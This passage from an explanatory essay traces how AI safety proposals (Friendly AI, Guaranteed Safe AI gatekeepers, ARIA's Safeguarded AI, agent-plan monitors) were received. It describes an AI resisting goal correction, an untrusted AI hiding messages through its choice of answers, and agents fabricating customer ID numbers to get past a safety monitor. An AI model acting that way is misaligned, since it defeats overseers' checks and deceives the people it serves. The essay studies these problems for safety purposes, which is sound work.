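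King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body set up by American nuclear power companies. One researcher credits the Institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had the backing of a government regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its assessments of members, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The Institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with each other. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", though they say their study is a single case.

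Responsible Care later moved in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, alongside a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his research with Lenox helped improve Responsible Care.

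### How much of this applies to AI?

The most consistent finding is that companies meet the requirements that somebody checks, usually in the cheapest way that will pass. Operating-system vendors mostly stopped at C2 or B1, aircraft manufacturers largely kept to testing, and chemical companies filled in their own assessments. There is no obvious reason AI companies would behave differently, so a rigorous safety method is unlikely to spread under a standard that accepts a cheaper one.

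The findings about individual developers are less certain to apply to AI engineers, because they come from surveys about business software some twenty years ago that measured acceptance more than behaviour. Still, usefulness and social pressure predicted acceptance of quite different methods. An AI engineer whose employer rewards fast releases also has the same reason to resist a slow procedure as the developers Hardgrave described.

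AI changes much faster than the products these standards covered. Blacker took seven years from the start of development to its rating, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. An evaluation that took seven years would finish long after everyone had stopped using the model. A standard for AI would have to work much faster or apply to things that outlast a single model, such as a company's testing procedures or the software that limits what a model can do. Judging testing procedures has a known risk, since Responsible Care also judged procedures rather than results.

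Measurement is probably the bigger difficulty. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has tests of particular behaviours but no agreed measure of how safe a system is overall. Without one, standards are likely to prescribe activities, such as writing a risk report, and outsiders will struggle to tell which companies take them seriously.

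AI may be easier to regulate than the chemical industry in one respect, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models and a small group is easier to watch. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms. The nuclear companies were also a small group, but they competed less than AI companies do and had a regulator that could shut them down.

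## Why did AI builders set aside the early Friendly AI proposals?

The early Friendly AI proposals never produced a worked-out method, so no standard could require one. Friendly AI is the programme, begun around 2001, to design an advanced AI whose goals would provably stay good for humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky was its chief theorist, and it was based at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

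The institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky thought such a system might rewrite its own code, get better at rewriting it, and quickly far surpass human ability. He called this a hard takeoff and doubted anyone could correct the system's goals afterwards. The institute therefore planned to finish a theory of safe goals, then build an AGI of its own before someone else built an unsafe one.

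### An AI that accepts correction

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to solve a problem with fixed goals. If programmers give an AI a goal, realise that they described it badly, and try to change it, the AI has a reason to resist, because the change would make it less likely to achieve its current goal.

His answer was to make the AI uncertain about its own goals. It would treat them as guesses about something outside itself, and treat its programmers' statements as evidence about that thing. He called this external reference semantics. For example (with invented numbers), an AI might be 80% sure that goal A is the right one and 20% sure that goal B is. Its programmers, who are right 95% of the time, then tell it that B is right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, its confidence in B becomes:

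(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

The AI now has a reason to welcome the correction, because it helps the AI find out what it is supposed to do.

The rest of the design went much deeper, and a developer in 2001 could have built only the simpler parts.

| Feature | What it was for | Could a developer build it in 2001? |
|---|---|---|
| External reference semantics | The AI treats its goals as uncertain and learns from correction | Yes, in a system with explicitly stated goals |
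| Improvements counter | The program shuts down if it improves itself unusually fast | Yes, in any self-improving program |
| Shaper/anchor semantics | The AI models what shapes its programmers' moral views, so it can spot their mistakes | Only in outline |
| Causal validity semantics | The AI recognises that fallible people designed its whole goal system | No, the AI would have to understand its own origins |
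| Convergence on shared human morality | The AI relies on what nearly all humans have in common, not on its programmers' personalities | No |

The improvements counter was the most practical item. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day, a simple check could page the programmers, save the program's state and shut it down once it made 50,000 within 24 hours. Yudkowsky admitted that this would miss a takeoff that happened through a few very large improvements. A bigger obstacle to using the counter was that few programs improved themselves at all. He modelled his example on Eurisko, an experimental system from the previous century.

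At this stage he did want other developers to use his ideas. The institute hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who would help other AI projects and could sign their confidentiality agreements. He recommended that companies that seriously expected to reach superhuman AI add each structural feature one step before the AI needed it, and teach it the 10% of moral content that would provide 90% of the benefit. He predicted that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI.

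The decision rule shows why a company might still have refused even a cheap feature. Yudkowsky wrote that no commercial system was likely to threaten humanity as of April 2001, and that his advice to companies was mainly meant to keep their systems compatible with later safety features. The private benefit was therefore small and distant. Companies also faced no penalty for refusing, and Yudkowsky wanted to keep it that way because he expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable".

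### A goal that nobody could program

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the part of the theory that described what a Friendly AI should aim for. It begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. There is an obvious sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called that his volition.

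Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we would like to be, wherever those wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If it could not predict people's wishes well enough, it should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

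The proposal doesn't explain how to calculate any of this. The AI takes a model of Fred's mind, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. Yudkowsky acknowledged this. He assumed that the developers would already have a generally intelligent AI that they could teach to do the task, and wrote that attempting it with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

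Yudkowsky thought that making an AI pursue the goal its developers meant was harder than choosing the goal. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Developers in 2004 could have agreed with all of this, but it didn't give them anything to build.

### Who would choose the goals?

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the institute had neglected politics. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) replied that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, and that the corporations and governments that owned them would choose the AIs' values, rather than the researchers. He expected corporations to choose profit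 and governments to choose political and military power. He thought that only a strong public movement and a government agency with enforcement powers could make those owners protect everybody else.

He also found the guidelines too vague to restrain anyone. The AI was supposed to learn which of its goals were "valid" or "mistaken", but the programmers or the AI would decide what those words meant. The full definition of Friendliness required the AI to analyse the minds of most of humanity, which it could do only once it was superintelligent. Until then, a company could define the terms to suit itself.

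Yudkowsky's case against regulation had the same central weakness. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could check. He compared it to requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into well-separated parts), since someone who doesn't understand the idea can still write code that looks modular. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests his fear was reasonable. But it also counts against relying on developers' goodwill, since outsiders could not have told whether a voluntary adopter had done the work.

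Hibbard held the same view nine years later. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he said he took the technical problems seriously but worried more that AI would serve a small, powerful group at everyone else's expense.

### Researchers who were building something else

Ben Goertzel should have been easy to persuade. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with a quote from him calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. In 2008 the institute helped fund his AGI project, OpenCog, and for a time he held the title of the institute's director of research.

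Yet Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, rejected its main claim, that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for this "Scary Idea" anywhere, so he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
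- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could still go badly wrong.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level.
- A takeoff that began without a provably Friendly design would probably produce an AI with no respect for humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the others. In the full post, which the technology think tank IEET republished, he also gives his reasons for doubting that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on our current understanding of physics. Nobody knew how to turn "safe" into a mathematically exact goal. The closest design he knew of to a provably safe one was his own, GOLEM, which needed far too much computing power to run.

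He wanted to build early systems instead, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics experimentally before deciding what to do next. This is sensible if early systems are safe to study, but the experiment would be dangerous if one of them could start a hard takeoff. So the disagreement was mostly about how suddenly AI would improve, and neither side could settle it with the systems that existed in 2010.

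Pei Wang, an AGI researcher who edited the field's journal, said the AGI community had ignored the Friendly AI approach "because people have not bothered to criticize it". He made the remark to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012).

Wang himself objected that the institute had the wrong kind of machine in mind. He defined intelligence as adapting to the world with insufficient knowledge and resources. The goals of such a system change with its experience, so no designer can fix them in advance. He thought making it safe would be more like bringing up a child than proving a theorem, and parents cannot demand a guarantee that their baby will never commit a crime. Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would change its means but protect its final goals, since it could hardly achieve a goal that it no longer had. He conceded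 that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible" and that it looked impossible at the time, but he thought the research was worth doing because there might be no other way to secure a good future.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed in a similar way about the theory's mathematical ideals. Goertzel pointed out that the usual arguments for reasoning by probability theory assume unlimited computing power, which no real machine has. Muehlhauser answered that a real machine could approximate the ideal. Even if it could, an approximation is less helpful to someone who wants a proof, unless they can also show that its errors are harmless.

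In his exchange with Hibbard, Muehlhauser wrote that nobody could build a Friendly AI from a reinforcement learner (a system that learns by trial and error to earn rewards) or from any other existing architecture. A developer who accepted Friendly AI theory would therefore have had to abandon their current system, with no finished design to replace it.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, a charity evaluator that donors had repeatedly asked to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he explained why he would not recommend the institute.

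He asked readers to imagine that the institute had finished its theory, built its AI, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument that it was Friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched it on. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no experiments. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where designers often prove a scheme secure and then discover the proof is wrong or that they defined security incorrectly. The software proofs described earlier have the same weakness, but an engineer who finds a mistake in a specification can usually fix it and try again.

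Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the plan itself. He expected people to keep building AI mainly as tools, however intelligent it became. That now looks wrong, since companies sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, like the ones that wrote Philipp's security software.

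Karnofsky's argument about races has held up better. Supporters of the institute had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that a programmer in that position would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so there was no reason to expect them to use Friendliness theory, which would almost certainly slow the project down. The delay term in the decision rule would therefore have weighed most heavily with the developers who most needed the theory.

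Finally, he thought events would probably make the theory irrelevant. A year earlier, in a conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published, he had compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, so it was better to start early than to do nothing. But when Karnofsky asked what useful research the institute had produced, Tallinn said its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what actually happened.

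### Is a partly safe AI worth having?

In 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala questioned the plan from a more sympathetic position. A complete theory might not be ready before somebody built AGI, so they argued for working on imperfect safety measures too. Their example compared a 10% chance of achieving full safety with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety:

0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

If "40% safety" means that the AI turns out well four times in ten, the imperfect measures give humanity the better chance.

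Yudkowsky replied that small, independent risks add up when an AI modifies itself many times. If each modification has a probability p of ruining the AI's goals, and the AI makes n modifications, the chance that its goals survive them all is (1 − p)^n. With a risk of one in a billion each time and a billion modifications:

(1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.37

That is a 63% chance of failure, from a risk that engineers would normally ignore. Some variations show that the result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

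| Risk of one in a billion per modification | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 million modifications | 0.1% |
| 1 billion modifications | 63% |
| 2 billion modifications | 86% |
| 1 billion modifications, with safeguards that catch and undo 99% of errors | 1% |
| 1 billion modifications that all succeed or fail together | One in a billion |

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on a very large number of modifications, independent risks, and irreversible errors. Fox and Sotala assume that partial safety is possible and lasts. The two calculations are closer than they look. If the imperfect measures leave a 37% chance of a good outcome, Fox and Sotala's approach is still the better choice, because 0.40 × 0.37 is about 0.15. With two billion modifications, the product falls to about 0.05, and trying for full safety becomes the better choice despite its low odds. None of these figures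 came from a real system, so they can illustrate the disagreement but can't establish who was right.

In an October 2013 discussion with Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, Yudkowsky explained why he expected errors to last. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. He trusted statistics as long as the next trial was like the previous ones, but he thought an AI that had become far more intelligent than its designers would be in a situation they had never tested. Amodei and Steinhardt answered that an AI that could not cope with new situations would also fail at ordinary tasks, and so would never become dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that this argument applied to an AI's beliefs, since "reality bites back" when a prediction is wrong. But he thought nothing similar would correct an AI's values, because a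 machine can understand the world perfectly well and still have the wrong goals.

### Whom the theory was for

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he had "never held out much hope" of taking his results to "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world. A project could use them only if, from the start, it had worked with far more concern for safety than any existing project. It did not have to be MIRI's own project, but MIRI wanted to gather a community of people who would do the research rather than influence somebody else.

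Low uptake was therefore partly intended, at least by 2013. This doesn't fit well with the Friendship Evangelist of 2001, whose whole job would have been to help other projects. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected Friendliness to add little to the effort of building an AI. By 2013 he expected 10% of the work to go into choosing the right goal and 90% into making the rest of the AI preserve it, so an adopter would have had to redesign almost everything.

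The proposals allowed some flexibility. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include the kind of vision system Google might build, one that learns from data and that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, as long as the component only formed beliefs and did not choose actions. But he considered it hopeless to take a finished AI made of such parts and then add Friendliness.

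Steinhardt described a sliding scale between technical work and persuasion. The more technical work safety researchers do, the later in a project developers can add the result. Building safety in from the start requires less technical work from them but much more persuasion. By this reasoning, MIRI had chosen the approach that most depended on outreach, even though its chief theorist had little hope of persuading ordinary projects. Its plan made sense only if a sufficiently careful group, perhaps MIRI itself, built AGI first.

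### From mathematics to policy

In 2014 MIRI published the research programme later known as its agent foundations agenda. Its questions included how an AI should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Mathematicians and computer scientists could study these questions, but a company would not have learned from the answers how to change its product.

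By then, AI developers were turning to deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. Training automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and developers do not write down its goals as a list they can inspect. External reference semantics had looked easy to add to a system with explicit goals, but there was no obvious way to add it to these networks.

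MIRI began new lines of research in 2017 and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it acknowledged that progress had been slower than it had hoped. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and communication over technical research, and that it wanted an international agreement between governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called giving up AI development "implausible to the point of impossibility" and had also argued against regulation. By 2024 his organisation had moved much closer to Hibbard's view that technical work would not be enough without politics.

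### Unfinished, ill-fitting or too complex?

AI developers took up almost none of the designs, but the concern behind them spread widely. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, says its founders' discussions with the institute and with Tallinn helped shape its understanding of AI risk. Tallinn later co-founded two organisations that study such risks. One, the Future of Life Institute, received $10 million from Elon Musk to distribute as grants, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other people had warned about AI too, so the institute was only partly responsible for spreading the concern. A warning is much easier to adopt than a design because a developer can accept it without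 changing any code.

Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard all worked on AGI themselves and engaged with Friendly AI theory in detail. They rejected it because they disagreed with its assumptions or found essential parts missing. Many other practitioners never responded, and the complexity and obscurity of the proposals may well explain why. *Creating Friendly AI* is nearly as long as a book, has its own glossary, and asks readers not to skip to the definition of Friendliness. Tallinn also found that the AI developers he talked to did not necessarily know about the problem.

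The evidence that the proposals were unfinished is much stronger. CompCert and seL4 showed that experts willing to do the work could complete a proof of real software. Nobody produced a comparable Friendly AI, not even the institute with the most reason to try. Yudkowsky had set coherent extrapolated volition aside by 2013 as too difficult for the time being, and Muehlhauser admitted that the whole project might be impossible. Without a finished design, better tools, a clearer manual or a legal requirement could not have led companies to adopt Friendly AI.

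The next obstacle would probably have been poor fit with the systems companies were building. A theory for AIs with explicit goals, completed in 2010, would have been of little use to a company training neural networks in 2020 unless it changed its whole approach. Even the improvements counter, which was finished and took little work to implement, suited hardly any existing program.

Practitioners eventually came to the idea of learning goals from people by another route. Steinhardt told Yudkowsky in 2013 that researchers were already inferring what drivers wanted from how they drove, and that developers would need such methods as they gave AI more complicated tasks. Yudkowsky doubted that commercial work of this kind would go far enough. AI companies later trained their models on human feedback, which also treats people's judgements as evidence of what they want. This method worked on their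 existing neural networks, though it had no accompanying proof.

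## Have proposals for mathematically guaranteed AI safety found users?

Training on human feedback gives a company no proof that its model will behave safely. A group of 17 researchers, including the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to get one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Their approach doesn't require first giving the AI good goals, the problem Friendly AI never solved. Whatever its goals, the AI could carry out a proposed action only with a checkable proof, relative to a model of the world, that harm is unlikely enough.

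The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the proposed action against both and issues a certificate that other people can check. Supporters call the combination a gatekeeper because the AI's output has to pass through it before affecting anything outside. The design doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works internally.

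Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of their proposal by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, where level 1 is ad hoc testing and level 4 is an automated search for inputs that make the AI misbehave. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the chance of failure that holds if the world model is right, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They want at least level 8 for strong guarantees, which rules out most of the testing AI companies do now.

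### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

Grid operators must keep supply close to demand at every moment, or customers may lose power. Suppose an AI decides every half hour how much the gas-fired power stations on a small grid should produce. Wind farms supply the rest, and batteries smooth out small differences. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part | What it contains | What it could get wrong |
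|---|---|---|
| World model | Demand will be 950 to 1,010 MW; wind will supply 180 to 240 MW; gas stations produce what the AI tells them to | A sudden cold spell, or a station that breaks down |
| Safety specification | Supply may fall short of demand by at most 50 MW and exceed it by at most 100 MW | It ignores overloaded power lines |
| Verifier | Works out the worst case for each proposal and compares it with the limits | A bug in the checking program |

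The AI proposes 800 MW of gas. The verifier calculates:

worst shortfall = 1,010 − 180 − 800 = 30 MW

worst surplus = 240 + 800 − 950 = 90 MW

Both are within the limits, so the proposal goes through. If the AI then tries to save fuel by proposing 770 MW, the worst shortfall is 60 MW and the gatekeeper blocks the proposal, even though the batteries would have been enough in most half hours. One drawback of a guarantee is that it stops the AI from taking some useful actions like this one.

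The world model only has to give a range that contains the true demand. Supporters call this a sound overapproximation. An operator can put limits on the total for a whole region even though nobody can predict when one household will switch on its kettle.

Sometimes reality will fall outside the range. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan verified for n steps will meet the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per half hour, this lower bound is 99.5% for a day but only 17% for a year. To raise the yearly bound to 98%, the chance of error would have to be about one in a million per half hour, and somebody would have to justify that number from data.

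Supporters therefore prefer guarantees that cover short periods, with a fallback. A simple, cautious backup controller stands by while the AI runs the grid. Before each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still return the grid to safety if it took over afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately. A monitor also compares the grid's behaviour with the world model's predictions and switches to the backup if they diverge.

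Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the beginning. Companies have to repeat safety tests for each new AI, but they could reuse a world model and specification. If those cost £10 million to build, verifying each new AI against them cost £100,000, and thorough testing cost £1 million per AI, the gatekeeper would be cheaper overall from the twelfth AI onwards. But somebody would have to pay the £10 million first, probably before anyone has shown that the gatekeeper works.

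### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, later answered objections, particularly those from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

In a 2024 critique, Dickson dismissed the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that provably could never make a dangerous virus. He thought that predicting how a virus would affect people would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. Ammann replied that a gatekeeper could use a much simpler test, comparing every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the sequence if any pairing might let the virus in. She admitted that this would also block some helpful gene therapies and was too hard for current technology. The test would cover only one route to harm, since DNA can also encode toxins, which don't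 infect anybody.

Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, proposed a far more achievable version in a comment on Ammann's post. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make any others. The proof would show only that the machine obeys the list, so people would still have to decide, without a proof, which sequences are dangerous.

In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the complaint that the world is too complex. They argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This shows at most that an AI could have such a model, whereas the gatekeeper needs one that people can inspect. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against being understandable. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety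 relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them.

Dickson also thought supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected that this was unfair to the 2024 paper, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. He is right about the paper, though readers can easily take "guaranteed" to mean that failure is impossible.

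### Harm that nobody can define

Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the world model would have to cover a large part of human life. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the AI believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a capable AI looks for ways around it.

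Ammann concedes most of this. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well and where individual choices average out, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

The disagreement centres on this concession. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he liked formal verification but thought many papers over-claimed. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he complained that advocates described closed, well-understood domains when discussing the approach's feasibility, but cited the dangers of AI in general when arguing for its importance. Ammann had written that the approach was meant for AIs that might be able to manipulate people psychologically. Another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation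 of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if such AIs could do only tasks with a formal specification. That share matters a great deal for adoption, because a company that sells a general assistant would have to give up most of its product to get the guarantee.

### Networks too large to verify

Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks, for example by calculating the range of outputs a network can produce from a given range of inputs. Omohundro agrees with critics that this is unlikely to be practical for the large networks behind current AI. He would instead require the network to supply a proof with each solution, so that the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Advances in machine-written proofs have made this response to critics more convincing than it was in 2024.

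An untrustworthy AI could still use its choice among acceptable answers to send a hidden message. If 1,024 different gas schedules would all pass the verifier, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024). Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. To make the answer unique, the grid operator might ask for the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

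Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the 2024 paper, and had turned down an offer to be a co-author. He called the proposal "vaporware", a term for products that developers announce but never deliver, and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects had only just begun.

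### What happened to ARIA's programme

Most of that funding came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs speculative research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. Besides producing research, ARIA hoped to change what developers everywhere did. It planned to demonstrate that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

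| | Original plan | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider aim | Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society more resilient to attacks and accidents |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Tools | Mainly for controlling physical systems | Also for software, computer hardware and scientific models |
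| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before final applications were due. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The strand would have paid a dedicated team to develop abilities that he now thought ordinary AI companies would soon produce anyway. He told two colleagues that ARIA would probably not select any of the applicants. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

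Ammann took over as programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, she repeats that AI had progressed faster than expected. She adds, without explaining why, that "timely international consensus" on gatekeepers had become less likely, which led the programme to concentrate on making society more resilient.

ARIA's account doesn't show that AI developers considered and rejected gatekeepers. The agency cancelled a research grant because it expected to get the same abilities for free. The remark about consensus concerns reaching international agreement in time to be useful, and faster AI progress alone would make that harder by leaving less time. Developers may well be unwilling to use gatekeepers, but that can't be known until someone offers them a working one.

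Dalrymple said he turned to information technology because projects there produce results sooner, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly, and because people would need tools to oversee AIs that carry out long research projects. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS had already shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers.

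By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was using its web page to invite teams to build security software "production-grade" enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they produce. This is a sensible place to start, but it tests a different proposal from the original plan, in which the proof would cover what an AI did in the world. Here an AI helps to write ordinary software, and the proof covers the software. If companies adopt the verified firewall, that will be good evidence of demand for verified firewalls but much weaker evidence of demand for gatekeepers.

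AI companies might instead use ARIA's tools to train models. Dalrymple expects them to want verification problems as training tasks for their next models, since a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. The companies would clearly benefit, because their models would become more capable, and they wouldn't have to put those models behind a gatekeeper.

### Checking the plans of AI agents

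AI agents already book flights, change customers' orders and edit code, so they are an obvious place to try a gatekeeper. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on agents' plans, most of them about how to specify, check or enforce safety rules. It found no single method that was reliable, covered every case, worked on long tasks, captured what people meant and left the agent useful.

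Specifications were again a weak point. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. These percentages are probably out of date, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable. The gap between valid form and right meaning is a more lasting problem, and it also occurs in other machine-written specifications.

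One study in the review used simulated customer transactions to measure how a monitor that blocked unsafe actions affected the agents' work. An agent might, for example, have to confirm a customer's identity before changing an order. The monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they often invented a customer's identification number to get past the check. The monitor blocked that too, so they invented another and made no progress on the task. Dantas and colleagues call this loss of usefulness the "verifier tax".

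Agent-C, another system in the review, avoids this tax by using a solver to rule out a forbidden action while the model is still generating it, so the model produces a permitted action instead. If a rule requires an identity check first, the agent carries out the check and continues.

| System | Effect on safety | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that blocks actions, with two small open-weight models | Stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions | Under 5% of tasks done safely and correctly in most settings |
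| Agent-C, with GPT-5 | Compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100% | Task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6% |
| ProbGuard, which predicts violations, with household agents | Unsafe behaviour fell by 65% | Agents still completed 80.4% of tasks |

The three studies used different tasks and models, so the rows are not directly comparable. The small models in the first row might have failed many of the tasks even without a monitor. But the contrast with Agent-C suggests that it matters a lot whether a gatekeeper offers the AI a safe alternative or simply refuses.

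All these systems check single actions or short sequences. The methods that verified whole plans handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task can take hundreds. The evidence is also limited. Dantas and colleagues rated their certainty as "very low" for seven of their nine main findings, including the verifier tax, mostly because each was based on one or two narrow studies. A later check found ten relevant papers that their search had missed.

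### Who uses such guarantees now?

Ammann lists passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as current or near-future applications. Some of these uses are well established, such as the verified software on the Paris Métro. But that software follows rules that engineers wrote, so there is no powerful AI whose proposals need checking. Railways show that proofs can support the safe control of physical machines, but not whether anyone would put a general-purpose AI behind a gatekeeper.

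Dantas and colleagues found that, of the methods for AI agents, only monitoring during operation had demonstrably reached production. Their example is LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses to protect its own agents. It combines a detector for attempts to trick the model, a check on the agent's reasoning, and a scan for insecure code. On one benchmark, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded by 90%, to 1.75%. LlamaFirewall is a useful filter, but it comes with no proof and no upper limit on the chance of harm.

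The review, which did not cover companies' private systems, found no published system that gives a formal guarantee for an agent's whole task. The best explanation for the proposal's lack of users so far is therefore that it is unfinished. A company that wanted a gatekeeper for a general assistant in 2026 could not have bought one. The next difficulty would probably be poor fit, since even the proposal's supporters exclude chatbots from its scope.

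Max Tegmark, another co-author, would use the law to create demand. In *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as American companies may not sell drugs without them. Drug companies can meet that requirement with clinical trials, which test a drug on a sample of patients rather than prove it safe. If AGI developers could also satisfy the law with tests, they would have little reason to build gatekeepers. If the law required proof before anyone knew how to provide it, it would effectively ban AGI.

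## Which alignment techniques did AI companies take up, and why those?

AI companies have adopted several techniques for making their models behave as intended. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. RLHF began partly as safety research and is now a common step in building AI models.

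### From backflips to chatbots

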